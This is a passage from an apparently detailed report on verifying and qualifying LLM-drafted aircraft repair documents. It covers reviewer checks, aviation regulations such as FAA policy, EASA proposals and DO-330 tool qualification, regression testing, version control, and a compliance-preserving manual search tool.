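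This is the most powerful of the checks, and a thorough specialist could find five of the six mistakes. The 30 mm spacing and the old edge distance conflict with documents the specialist already has, and the nonexistent test has no report. The wrong load is harder to find because the arithmetic based on it may be correct. A specialist who repeats the calculation with the load from the draft will get the same wrong answer, and only one who checks the load data will find the error.

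The missing flight limit is even harder to catch, because there is no sentence to trace. The specialist has to know that the fatigue evaluation is unfinished and that the instructions should therefore contain a limit. The blocked rivet may not be visible on the drawings.

AI also makes it less clear who counts as the author. If an engineer prompts the LLM, reads the result and signs as the verifier, only one person has examined the document, whereas in the ordinary process both a writer and a checker would have. To keep the check independent, the organisation should treat the engineer who prompted the AI as the author and give the draft to someone else to verify. The verifier also needs the original sources, since an AI-generated summary may repeat the mistakes in the draft.

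### Compliance matrices

A compliance matrix is a table that links each requirement to the evidence that the design meets it. Aircraft manufacturers use one to track thousands of requirements, and CASA publishes templates for airlines and other operators. For the doubler, part of the matrix might look like this, with requirements from CS-25, EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes:

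| Requirement | Subject | Evidence for the doubler |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.305 | Strength under the required loads | Stress analysis |
| CS 25.571 | Fatigue and damage tolerance | Crack-growth analysis, inspection plan and any flight limit |
| CS 25.603 | Suitability of materials | Material specification or test report |
| CS 25.609 | Protection against corrosion and other deterioration | Notes on the drawing |
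| CS 25.1325 | Static pressure system | Confirmation that the repair does not disturb the air near a static port |

A reviewer checks that each requirement in the matrix has evidence, and that each piece of evidence exists and addresses the requirement beside it. This check shows that the cited material test report does not exist. Software can find missing documents automatically by looking up every cited document number in the company's archive. The reviewer can also find the missing flight limit if they compare the matrix's fatigue entry with the mechanics' instructions.

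The wrong load would probably pass a check against the matrix, because the row for CS 25.305 points to a real stress analysis and its conclusion is that the repair is strong enough. The matrix shows that someone has addressed the requirement, but not that they did so correctly.

A matrix also depends on a complete list of requirements. If the LLM writes both the list and the evidence and omits the static port, the reviewer will see no empty row where it should be. The list should therefore come from a template or an engineer before the LLM begins.

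### Controlled language and structured documents

Many mechanics read English manuals as a second language. The ASD-STE100 specification, or Simplified Technical English, makes such manuals harder to misread. It has writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, most of which have one meaning and one part of speech. For example, "test" is approved as a noun but not as a verb, so a writer uses "do a test". A sentence in a procedure may have at most 20 words and should normally give one instruction. Companies can add their own technical names and verbs.

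Software can flag long sentences and unapproved words, and an LLM can easily follow most controlled-language rules. But a wrong instruction, such as "Drill the holes 30 mm apart", can be just as simple and clear as the correct one. The rules catch none of the six mistakes directly, though they help reviewers, who can check a short instruction more easily than a vague one. An AI system that simplifies the text could also change its meaning. For example, it could shorten "If the gap is more than 0.5 mm, install a shim" to "Install a shim", which fits the style rules better but drops the condition.

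S1000D is an international specification for organising technical publications. A manufacturer divides its manuals into small units called data modules and keeps them in a shared database, so the same warning or procedure can appear in several manuals without anyone retyping it. Each module has a code, an issue number and information about the aircraft it applies to. A one-off repair for a single airline would rarely need S1000D, but the manufacturer might use it if it added the doubler to the repair manual as a standard repair.

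Each module also records its verification status, which starts as unverified. The organisation that produced the module normally carries out the first verification, and the customer may carry out the second. The record shows whether the reviewers worked at a desk, on the actual equipment, or both. A database can therefore keep an AI-written module out of the published manual until a person changes its status.

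Software also checks that a module has the right structure. A procedure must have a place for the required tools, the spare parts and the safety conditions, so an LLM could not leave out the safety section. But it could write that no safety conditions apply, and the software would accept this. Sharing text between manuals also spreads any mistake in it. A module reused in the wrong place could cause the same kind of error as in the Beech 1900 manual, where one figure was used for two different drums.

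### Desk reviews and trials

In a desk review, people with different jobs go through a procedure together before anyone uses it. For the doubler, the group might include the stress engineer, the planner, an inspector and a mechanic who has done similar repairs. At each step they ask what the mechanic will see, which tools the mechanic will need, and what condition the aircraft will be in. The planner may notice that the job card and the drawing give different rivet spacings. The mechanic may remember that a frame runs behind this part of the skin and ask how anyone will get a tool in.

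A desk review can find omissions that a comparison of texts would miss. A mechanic in a desk review of the Air Midwest manual could have warned that people might adjust only the cable tension instead of doing the whole procedure. But reviewers will not find a mistake they all share, and they will seldom repeat a fatigue calculation.

In the next stage, a mechanic who did not help to write the procedure follows it literally, on an aircraft or a realistic copy, while an observer notes every hesitation and departure from the text. The mechanic should preferably not be an expert in the task, since experts tend to correct bad instructions without noticing. The trial would reveal the blocked rivet. A trial fitting might also have helped the team that cut the splice plate on the Japan Airlines 747.

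Trials rarely reveal errors in the justification, because a doubler designed for the wrong load fits as well as a correct one. Trials are also expensive, so manufacturers reserve them for selected procedures. A one-off repair may well be the first time anyone carries out the whole procedure. The repairer can reduce the risk by practising the difficult steps on a scrap panel.

### Revision control

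Under revision control, each document has an issue number, a date and a list of changes, and the organisation withdraws old copies. The engineer who prepares the doubler file should list the revision of every source. A verifier can then see whether the edge distance came from an old issue of the repair manual.

AI adds a further problem because a RAG system searches its own copy of the manuals, which may be out of date even when the company's official library is current. The list of sources should therefore come from what the system retrieved rather than what the engineer assumes it used.

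The other problem is unrequested changes. An engineer who asks an LLM to correct a spelling mistake in a job card may get back a completely rewritten card, with a different torque value ten steps later. Ordinary comparison software can show every difference between the two versions, and a reviewer can reject any change that nobody requested. This check is reliable and takes little effort, but it shows only what changed, so it will miss any mistake that was already in the first version.

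The wrong load is the most worrying of the six mistakes. Controlled language, structured documents, trials and revision control would all probably miss it. The repair depends on one specialist checking the load against the original data, even when the draft looks excellent.

### Tools in use and on trial

Companies have begun to apply generative AI to technical documents, but have published very little about the errors it makes.

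GE Aerospace, which makes aircraft engines, has an AI assistant for engineers who assess newly made parts that do not match their specifications and decide whether to use, repair or scrap them. These assessments take up 35 percent of engineering time, according to the company's one-page summary, *Generative AI*. GE trained the assistant on 30 years of records of such parts, as well as drawings, specifications and engine manuals. The company reports savings of "thousands of hours" and more reliable decisions, but the summary includes no test of reliability. The task resembles the assessment of the dent, except that the parts are new rather than damaged in service.

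GE Aerospace (2024) also announced a tool, developed with Microsoft and Accenture, that would let airlines and leasing companies find maintenance records in minutes. The leasing company Carlyle Aviation Partners was the first to try it, in a private preview. Finding records is less risky than writing them, but a missed record of an earlier repair could still mislead an engineer.

In May, Airbus (2026) announced an agreement with the French AI company Mistral AI that includes automating the production of technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters. Airbus also wants to use AI to support engineers during development, testing and certification. Some of the joint work has begun, but the announcement does not specify which parts and contains no results. Airbus can run the models on its own computers, which protects confidential data but does not make the answers more accurate.

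Other companies sell AI for similar purposes. TrustFlight (2025) launched software that is used to write aviation manuals and connects to a company's quality and safety systems. It described the software's AI assistance as reliable, but that claim comes from a press release, not a published finding.

The German Aerospace Center has a research project on certification documents. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes a database that would bring together regulations and standards from many organisations as a basis for AI tools. Software divides each document into passages, tables and figures, and stores each one with its source, page and references. One planned tool would check a description of an aircraft against the regulations, and another would look for missing evidence.

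The project shows how hard it is to prepare reliable source data. Early attempts to recognise headings failed because the document formats varied so much. The researchers have created the first entries, but they consider checking the whole database by hand an extremely large task, so they are testing random checks of individual entries. Each entry will have a field showing whether a person has verified it. A random sample can indicate roughly how many entries are faulty, but an engineer working on the doubler needs to know whether the entry on corrosion protection is right. If the software lost a line of that regulation, a reviewer who compared the AI's answer with the database would miss the error because the two would match.

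Stoppa and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their own system. They think existing aviation chatbots are often accurate, but that companies are unlikely to use them seriously in certification until good aviation-specific tests exist.

Xcert AI, a Swiss startup that sells software for certification paperwork, took part in a six-month trial with the European Space Agency on writing formal requirements for a new mission control system. Its chief executive, Marc-Elian Bégin, told The Air Current that the output reached expert level in about 50 percent of cases and that the software reduced effort by 57 percent, counting the time for review and corrections.

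These figures come from the company, and they concern a control system on the ground rather than an aircraft repair. They are at least plausible together, because an expert can often correct a mediocre draft faster than write a new one. But they omit how many errors remained after the review, which matters most for safety, and how bad the other half of the output was. A draft can fall short of expert level because of awkward wording, which is harmless, or because it lacks a requirement, which could be dangerous.

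None of these sources provides a measured rate of critical errors or of errors that checks missed. The companies show demand for AI drafting and probably that it saves time, but not that existing checks work as well on AI drafts as on engineers' drafts.

### Rules for the authorities' own staff

The US regulator has applied much the same approach to its own employees. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), also known as Notice 1370.52, set an interim policy for FAA employees and contractors from 23 March 2025, with a cancellation date one year later. It allowed them to use generative AI under several conditions:

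- They could use only software that the FAA had approved.
- Employees had to discuss their use of AI with their immediate manager, and contractors with the FAA official responsible for their contract or work.
- They could not cite AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision.
- A person had to review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness.
- They could not enter non-public information into tools outside the government's secure systems.

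The ban on citing AI as evidence is also a useful principle for the dent repair. An FAA engineer could use an LLM to find the regulation on fatigue, but the approval would have to rest on the regulation and the analysis, not on LLM output indicating that the doubler complied. The ban on entering non-public information also matters, since repair files often contain a manufacturer's confidential data. In an appendix, the FAA warned that there is often no sign when a language model's answer is inaccurate.

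A newer order, dated 26 August (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), covers the whole department, including the FAA. It requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final action document. This is slightly more demanding than the FAA notice, which required human review but did not specify the reviewer's qualifications.

The department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a proper archive. Seven days may be enough for routine correspondence, but it would be far too short for a draft repair approval. A fatigue crack may take years to appear, and investigators would then want to know where a wrong figure came from.

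Neither policy governs the airline's engineer or the manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Transportation's policy expressly excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. The FAA notice applies to employees and contractors and does not mention DERs or the staff of ODA companies, who approve a lot of engineering data on the agency's behalf. An FAA engineer who approved the doubler would therefore have had to follow the notice, but a DER would apparently have followed only the ordinary rules for designees.

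### Advice to applicants and disclosure

Authorities have given applicants some advice about AI. In New Zealand, Ray suggested that design approvers record which model and version they used, who ran it, when and for what purpose. They should also record the human review and sign-off, state when AI informed a decision, and revalidate the model if it changes. Ray gave this advice at a seminar. It was not a legal requirement, and it concerned the approver's own records rather than any duty to tell the authority that AI had drafted a document.

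The European approach would give authorities more information at the start. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed asking applicants to describe an AI system's intended function, its limits, the human role, its data sources, the evidence that it works, and how they will monitor it. Authorities could also ask what the system should not be used for and whether the human role is realistic. EASA suggested these questions for early discussions about AI in aviation generally, including systems on board aircraft, but a national authority could easily adapt them for a design firm that drafts compliance documents with an LLM.

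Supporters of the present system may see no reason to disclose AI use, since the authority judges the finished document. A label could also mislead reviewers, who might examine AI-written documents closely and check the others less carefully, although an engineer's draft can contain the same wrong load. And nearly every document may soon involve AI, even if only to find a source or correct the grammar.

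A record of AI use is still valuable because a verifier who knows that an LLM transcribed the job card will compare all the figures, including those an experienced planner would never get wrong. The record also lets a company find related documents if a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake. Detailed internal records provide both benefits without a label on the job card. Informal use makes such records harder to keep. Ray cites a 2024 figure from the consultancy PwC that about 67 percent of engineers use AI or machine learning informally in design or analysis. The figure is not specific to aviation or to text, but even a much smaller share would mean companies could not be sure which drafts involved AI.

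### What a signature proves

The main objection to this view is that a signature shows who is responsible for a document but does not make it correct. An inspector watched the trim test on the Colgan aircraft and accepted the result, and the elevator trim still moved the wrong way. Responsibility can motivate people to be careful, and it lets investigators know whom to ask afterwards, but it cannot help a specialist notice a wrong load in a 60-page report that otherwise looks excellent.

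Supporters can reasonably reply that the rules require much more than a signature. In Europe, the signatory works within a system that includes independent verification, and the authority has examined that system. Nobody can prove that a human-written document is free of errors either, yet aviation has become very safe with such documents. A signatory who has not had time to check the draft can refuse to sign it, and an authority can withdraw the approval of a firm whose staff sign without checking.

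This reply is convincing if people check AI drafts as well as they check other drafts, but their checking could easily become less thorough. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 percent of engineers' drafts contain a critical error and that reviewers catch nine out of ten of these drafts. Four documents in every 1,000 then reach the mechanic with a critical error. If AI halves the error rate to 2 percent, but reviewers come to trust the drafts and catch only seven out of ten of the faulty ones, the number rises to six. Comparing AI and human drafts therefore cannot show whether existing checks are enough without evidence on how well reviewers perform.

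Volume could have a similar effect. If a firm uses AI to produce three times as many repair schemes with the same number of verification engineers, each scheme will get about a third of the checking time, though the signatures will look the same as before. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the person needs a clear and workable role. ARSA's impression from the 2026 FAA and EASA conference was that the US administration aims to have people "on the loop" instead, which usually means that they supervise a system without approving each result.

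The supply of competent signatories could also shrink. Ryan Kee, who runs maintenance strategy at the regional airline CommuteAir, worries about staff who get answers from a tool without the knowledge to understand them, according to Aviation Week. Engineers learn to recognise an implausible load partly by working out many loads themselves. If junior engineers mostly edit AI drafts, they may lack that judgement when they become verifiers. Delta's representative was less worried and said the technology helped people find information faster. Both may be right, because Delta's example is about looking things up and Kee's concern is about understanding the answer.

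A firm can deal with several of these problems under the present rules. It can bar whoever prompted the AI from verifying the result, give verifiers the original sources, and limit how many documents each verifier signs in a week. It can also keep the AI's first draft and count the errors that reviewers find. With these measures, there is a strong case for relying on existing checks in tasks such as transcribing a job card, where a planner can compare every figure with the drawing in a few minutes.

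This view is weaker for the strength and fatigue analysis. Fully verifying the analysis may take the specialist almost as long as writing it, in which case the firm would save little by using AI. The firm therefore has an incentive to check only a sample of the figures, or those that look odd. According to EASA, a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. But a firm that checks only some of the figures is relying on the AI for the rest.

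## The view that the AI tool itself must be qualified

A firm that leaves some figures in an AI draft unchecked needs another reason to trust them. Supporters of tool qualification think that reason should be evidence about the tool: a precise description of its task, tests showing that it does the task reliably, and control over later changes. Engineers who write aircraft software have worked this way for decades. They may drop a check if they have good enough evidence about the tool that replaces it.

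### EASA's rule on unverified output

In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA exempts AI tools from qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. If an approved organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, EASA says it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

Whether a firm must qualify an LLM depends on how the firm uses it. Two design firms could use the same LLM to draft the same strength report for the dent repair. The firm that has a specialist trace every figure to its source may not have to qualify the LLM, while the firm that checks only the figures that look odd needs evidence that the LLM gets the rest right.

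The extent of checking is therefore decisive, and partial checking protects less than it may seem to. If the file for the doubler contains 200 figures and one is wrong, a specialist who checks 20 at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake. The specialist can improve the odds by checking the loads and rivet spacing before the page numbers, but the mistake may be in a figure that nobody thought important. Checking figures also will not reveal that a warning is missing.

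The rule also limits how much a firm can save. A firm has little reason to qualify a tool that drafts job cards, because a planner can check them quickly. For a fatigue analysis, the firm saves a lot of time only if it checks the tool's output less, and it must then pay to qualify the tool.

EASA offered the paper as a contribution to international discussion, not as a regulation. EASA wants each area of aviation to have its own "risk-based filter" for deciding which tools need qualification. The paper does not define full verification, so an engineer could compare every number in a draft with its source and call this a full check in good faith, even if the draft left out a flight limit. A firm that wanted to rely on the exemption would need to write down what the verifier checks, including omissions, and record each check.

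### How DO-330 works

DO-330 is the aviation industry's main guidance on tool qualification. The US standards body RTCA publishes it, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same guidance as ED-215. It covers software tools, which O'Reilly's *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* describes as programs that help engineers develop, transform, test or analyse other software. A compiler, for example, translates a programmer's code into instructions for a computer, and a faulty one could put an error into flight-control software even if the programmer's code was correct.

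According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet an objective of the software guidance without verifying its output. *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* (Zhou, Chen and Zhang, 2023) cites a similar FAA requirement for tools whose results are the only evidence that an objective has been met. EASA's rule for AI tools extends this principle to other kinds of work.

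The level of qualification depends partly on what the tool could do wrong. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from another tool vendor, gives three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a check and could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other checks or development work.
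- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but engineers do not use its result to justify dropping anything else.

The level also depends on the software that the tool helps to produce. Aircraft software ranges from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would have minor effects. Engineers combine the two to find the tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

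| What the tool could do wrong | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the tool's user supplies most of the evidence by writing down what the tool must do, recording its version and the computer it runs on, and testing it on that computer against those requirements. At the most demanding levels, the tool's developer must also show how it designed, coded and tested the tool. The *DO-330 Tool Qualification Package (PN 3101)*, a commercial set of review checklists, covers plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance, as well as the tool's requirements, design description, test procedures, test results and installation report.

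Tool suppliers often sell qualification evidence with the product. Zhou and colleagues report that most aircraft software projects in China use commercial tools that come with a qualification package, and that engineers there have very little experience qualifying tools they built themselves.

DO-330 does not apply directly to repair instructions. According to AdaCore, which makes programming tools, its creators wanted to encourage its use outside aircraft software. TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations* lists aeronautical databases and safety assessment among the possible areas. But AdaCore notes that a project must establish its criteria and levels before applying the guidance. The table above relies on software levels, and a repair drawing does not have one. Any level assigned to an LLM that writes repair text is therefore an analogy, and an authority could reasonably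 choose a different level.

### Three tools for the doubler

Suppose the firm that designs the dent repair has an LLM draft the job card. A planner who did not prompt the LLM compares every step and figure with the approved drawing and looks for anything missing. The LLM could insert an error, but the firm relies on the planner's check rather than the LLM's accuracy, so the LLM would not need to be qualified.

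If the LLM drafts the strength and fatigue analysis and the structures specialist checks only a sample of the figures, the rest go into the approved data unchecked, much as a compiler's output goes into an aircraft's software. Criterion 1 is therefore the closest match. A doubler failure in flight could tear open the pressurised cabin, so the closest software level is A and the tool would need TQL-1. If the LLM instead drafted instructions for replacing a reading light, with the same sampling, the closest level might be D and the tool would need TQL-4.

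The firm could also have a planner write the job card and use an LLM, instead of a second person, to check it against the drawing. The LLM can miss a wrong rivet spacing but cannot put one on the card. Under criterion 3 it would need only TQL-5, even though a failure of the repair could be catastrophic. If the firm also cancelled its desk review because the LLM had found no discrepancies, criterion 2 would apply and the tool would need TQL-4.

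A checker gets the lightest level even for such a dangerous repair because an error it misses does harm only if someone else made the error and every other check also missed it. This is much less reassuring if an LLM both writes and checks the job card, because the same model may misread the same blurred figure twice. It would be safer to treat the writer and checker as a single drafter whose output is unverified, which would need TQL-1 for the doubler.

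### What EASA has proposed for AI

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act.

According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone-rules website 120magl, an organisation would have to define how it will meet the specifications and document the result. It would rate the possible harm from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact), estimate how likely that harm is, and use both to determine how much assurance the system needs. The system would also have to explain its output to users in a way they can act on.

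The proposal measures likelihood per hour of operation, which suits equipment on an aircraft but not a drafting tool. An LLM may run for a minute to produce the scheme for a repair that stays on the aircraft for 20 years. A rate per document would make more sense, and EASA or the firm would have to work out how to convert between the two.

The NPA covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. According to 120magl, it excludes systems that could fail catastrophically, systems that keep learning while in use, hybrid AI with a high safety impact, and AI verification tools without independent human checks. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with methods that reason from stored knowledge or logic, and EASA puts LLMs in this category. An LLM that wrote the doubler's fatigue analysis would therefore probably fall outside the proposal.

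The exclusion of AI verification tools matters even more for the job card. By analogy with DO-330, an LLM that replaced the planner's check would need only the lightest qualification, but under the NPA the firm would have no route to approval for it because EASA has not yet proposed requirements for such a tool. The lack of requirements does not mean that the firm could use the LLM freely.

The NPA is also a general framework, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had to respond to the comments. The second proposal had not yet appeared.

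EASA's concept papers cover more kinds of AI but have less force. They set objectives for developers and give an early indication of what the agency may require. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA included LLMs in its long-term plans but limited its guidance to machine learning, and said this guidance was not yet definitive or detailed. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and completes the agency's planned technical scope, which includes LLMs. Comments were due by 12 August, and in early December EASA still labelled the paper "Proposed".

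The framework behind these papers calls for much of the same evidence as DO-330, such as defined requirements, tests and configuration control. It also calls for evidence of how developers chose and labelled their data, whether the data represent real use, how well the system handles unusual inputs, and how the organisation will monitor it once it is in use. EASA considers a machine-learning model's behaviour inseparable from its data and learning process.

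It is less clear how far either document covers the software that design and repair organisations use in their offices. Issue 02 has a section on design organisations, but its detailed maintenance examples cover planning corrosion inspections and detecting damage in X-ray and similar images, not writing instructions. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of work separate from both the rulemaking and Issue 03. A firm that wants to qualify a repair-drafting tool today would have to agree on the requirements with its authority case by case.

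### The Lufthansa Group study

The Lufthansa Group has worked with EASA on a tool much closer to repair instructions, an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant. The group investigated it under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which lets a company explore a new technology with the agency. Martin Ricklin, Marcel Bauer and Urszula Szamotulska presented the work in Cologne on 28 August 2025, according to EASA's conference agenda (2025). Ricklin, of Swiss International Air Lines, also joined a panel that day on AI tools inside approved organisations.

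The study could answer several questions about qualification, since a mechanic who accepts a wrong diagnosis may replace a healthy part and leave the faulty one in place. But EASA's account of the conference covers only the study's subject. It includes no error rate, no comparison with mechanics working without the assistant, and no view on whether the tool would need qualification.

A year later, EASA chose Xcert AI, the certification assistant from the European Space Agency trial, as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at the same conference. AVweb reported that attendees would vote for the winners. Its selection shows that EASA considers such tools interesting, but does not replace test results.

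### Standards still in draft

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US standards body, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe it as guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning. The standard would therefore apply to a camera system that recognises runways, but it could apply to an LLM on a stress engineer's computer only by analogy, as with DO-330.

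The publication date of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE at one point aimed for December 2025, but by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The latest plan was to publish at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. EUROCAE's page about the committee gives June 2027 as the target for a supporting document.

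ISO 22440 may be more relevant to AI drafting. This draft international standard deals with functional safety, which means ensuring that a system's failures do not cause unacceptable harm. According to ELISA, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The draft is not specific to aviation, and a firm could not assume that EASA or the FAA would accept a tool because it met the appendix.

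### Open-ended inputs and a narrow task

Even with a finished standard, an LLM would be hard to qualify because nobody can list in advance all the combinations of input it might receive. A compiler accepts only code that follows the rules of a programming language, so its developers can describe every kind of valid input. But an LLM that drafts repairs may receive a typed damage report, a photograph of a dent, a scanned drawing from the 1980s and an email from the manufacturer.

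EASA expects developers to define the conditions in which an AI system will operate, which is difficult even for more limited systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining these conditions and tracing them from the whole system down to its neural networks as key remaining challenges in applying EASA's framework.

Supporters of qualification can reply that a firm could qualify an LLM for only one narrow task, such as copying rivet data from its own drawing template to its own job card template for one family of aircraft. Ordinary software would reject any other document before it reached the model. The firm could then describe the inputs fairly completely and test the tool on realistic examples.

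This view is much more plausible when the task is narrow, but a narrow task also removes some of the reason for using an LLM. Engineers like LLMs because they can handle untidy inputs. If every input follows a template, a conventional program may work just as well and be much easier to qualify. Qualifying an LLM is most useful for tasks where the inputs vary only in limited ways, such as finding damage dimensions in reports that word the same information differently.

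### Varying answers

A compiler run twice on the same code with the same settings normally produces the same result. An LLM often chooses among several likely next pieces of text, so two runs can produce different job cards. *Use as Directed?* (2025), a comparison of software tools for checking research papers, warns that identical prompts may not give the same response, especially when a supplier changes the model without disclosing it.

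A firm can reduce this variation by making the software always pick the most likely piece. Some variation may remain, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can change which piece ranks highest. A slightly different wording of the damage report could also change the answer. Even if the tool always gave the same answer to the same report, that answer could be wrong.

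Variation in an LLM's answers is a smaller problem for documents than for equipment in flight, because the text of a job card stays the same once it is written, and the planner checks the exact version that the mechanic will use. But this variation weakens qualification tests, since an LLM that answers a question correctly once may answer it incorrectly the next time. Testers would have to run each case several times and count a dangerous error in any run as a failure.

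### Supplier updates and version control

Many LLMs run on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may change the model while keeping the product's name. The firm's test results would then describe software it no longer uses. *Use as Directed?* recommends that toolmakers use a stable version under their own control.

When a conventional tool changes, engineers can often avoid repeating the whole qualification. They identify which functions the change affects and collect new evidence for those, an approach known as change impact analysis. Bhagat and Jingar (2013), in *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification*, explored it in a case study of automated test equipment. If a programmer corrects the layout of a printed report, for example, the part that compares measurements may need no new tests.

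Repeating only the tests relevant to a change works badly for a retrained LLM. Training can adjust billions of numbers in the model at once, and engineers cannot reliably tell which tasks the changes will affect. An update meant to improve the model's French could alter how it reads a table of rivet sizes. The firm should therefore treat a retrained model as a new tool and repeat all the tests.

The usual solution is to freeze the version. To do this properly, a firm would need to control more than the model:

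- the exact model file, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any change;
- the instructions that the firm gives the model with every request;
- the settings that affect how the model chooses its words;
- the software that searches the manuals and divides them into passages;
- the programs that convert drawings and scans into text.

The firm cannot freeze the manuals, because mechanics must work from current data. It should instead record which revision the tool used for each draft and run a short set of tests whenever a revision changes the layout or terminology. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a firm that has paid to qualify an old one will be reluctant to replace it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the firm needs a contract that keeps the frozen version available.

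### Regression tests

Engineers repeat a regression test after a change to check that nothing has become worse. For the doubler, the firm could collect past repairs for which experienced engineers have established the correct job cards. The collection should include awkward cases: a scheme with a temporary flight limit, a drawing with two similar spacings, an outdated manual page among the current ones, and a request that the tool should reject.

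*Use as Directed?* recommends testing the tool against answers that people have prepared, and repeating the tests every time the tool or its underlying LLM changes. The human answers are essential because an LLM that writes both the job cards and the expected answers may repeat its own mistakes and pass.

These tests are good at detecting when an update has broken something, but less good at showing that the tool was safe in the first place, because a dangerous error may be too rare to appear in the test set or may occur only with an unusual drawing. The firm also has to keep the test cases out of the model's training data and instructions, or the tool may reproduce the answers.

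### Unknown training data

An aircraft manufacturer that trains a small model to detect corrosion can examine every image it used, but a firm that buys a general-purpose LLM cannot examine all of its training text. The firm will not know whether that text included an obsolete repair manual, a student's incorrect stress calculation or thousands of job cards for another aircraft.

The AI Act will not help much. It requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide a summary of their training content, as EASA explained in a presentation on the law. A summary may show that the supplier used technical websites, but not which edge-distance value appeared on them.

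One response is to control the documents that the model receives with each question. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center's certification project, takes this approach and proposes a way to make both the data and the model transparent to meet EASA's demands. An engineer can then trace an answer to a regulation in the database. But the model still relies on its training to interpret the regulation, and it may fill gaps in the documents with material from that training.

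The evidence required depends on the tool qualification level (TQL). At TQL-5, a user can largely treat the tool as a closed box and test whether it does its job. At TQL-1, the developer must provide detailed evidence of how it built the tool, but a general-purpose LLM has no design that traces each requirement to particular lines of code. An LLM that drafts fatigue analyses for people to check only by sampling would save engineers the most time, but by analogy with DO-330 it would need TQL-1, for which the evidence is hardest to obtain.

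### A simpler checker after the model

A more practical option is to leave the LLM unqualified and check its output with a simpler program. This program would compare every number, unit, part number and document reference in the draft with the approved source, and block the draft if anything did not match. Engineers could describe exactly what it does, test it thoroughly and qualify it in the ordinary way. Engineers in other industries use similar arrangements. A report on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes an example of a monitor for systems that contain AI, with paths for recovering from faults.

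In the faulty doubler file described earlier, such a program could find up to four of the six mistakes. It would detect that the job card and drawing give different rivet spacings, that the archive contains no report of the cited test, and that the edge distance comes from an old revision. It could also find the missing flight limit if the template had a required field for it. It would not detect that a frame blocks one of the rivets. It would probably miss the wrong load, because the LLM copied a real figure from the wrong part of the table.

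EASA's exemption would therefore cover only what the program verifies. A firm could reasonably stop checking the rivet spacings by hand, but a specialist would still have to check the choice of load and the engineering argument. The program also needs source data in a form it can read. If the drawing is a scan and a second AI model has to extract the figures, the firm is relying on that model too.

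With good structured data, the checker could be very reliable for job cards. But if software can look up the correct rivet spacing to check the LLM's figure, it could also put that spacing on the card, leaving the LLM to write only the surrounding text.

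## The view that AI should not write safety content

Some engineers and researchers would not let an LLM write even the text around the figures. One argument is that mechanics should read approved instructions exactly as issued, so AI may find a passage but not rephrase it. This mainly concerns mechanics and planners. Another argument, which concerns the people who justify a repair or a reactor design, is that engineers discover problems while they write a safety argument, so a firm that gives the writing to an LLM also gives it part of the engineering.

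### A search tool that leaves the manual alone

Airline mechanics usually read the manufacturer's manuals in an official viewer that the airline cannot modify. Jo (2026), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, describes a search tool for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) that works beside this viewer. Jo assumes that technicians must read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version means the same. This is stricter than the European rule on job cards, which permits accurate copying.

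The tool works in four steps:

1. Software builds an index from the manual's chapter and task titles, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal". It leaves out the procedures, because manufacturers revise them more often than the titles.
2. A technician types a question in ordinary words. The software represents the question and the titles as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and selects the 50 closest titles.
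3. An LLM receives the question and the 50 titles, with their codes and chapters, and returns only a list of numbers that ranks them. If it returns anything else, the software keeps the original order.
4. The technician looks through the top results, previews them, and opens the right one in the official viewer.

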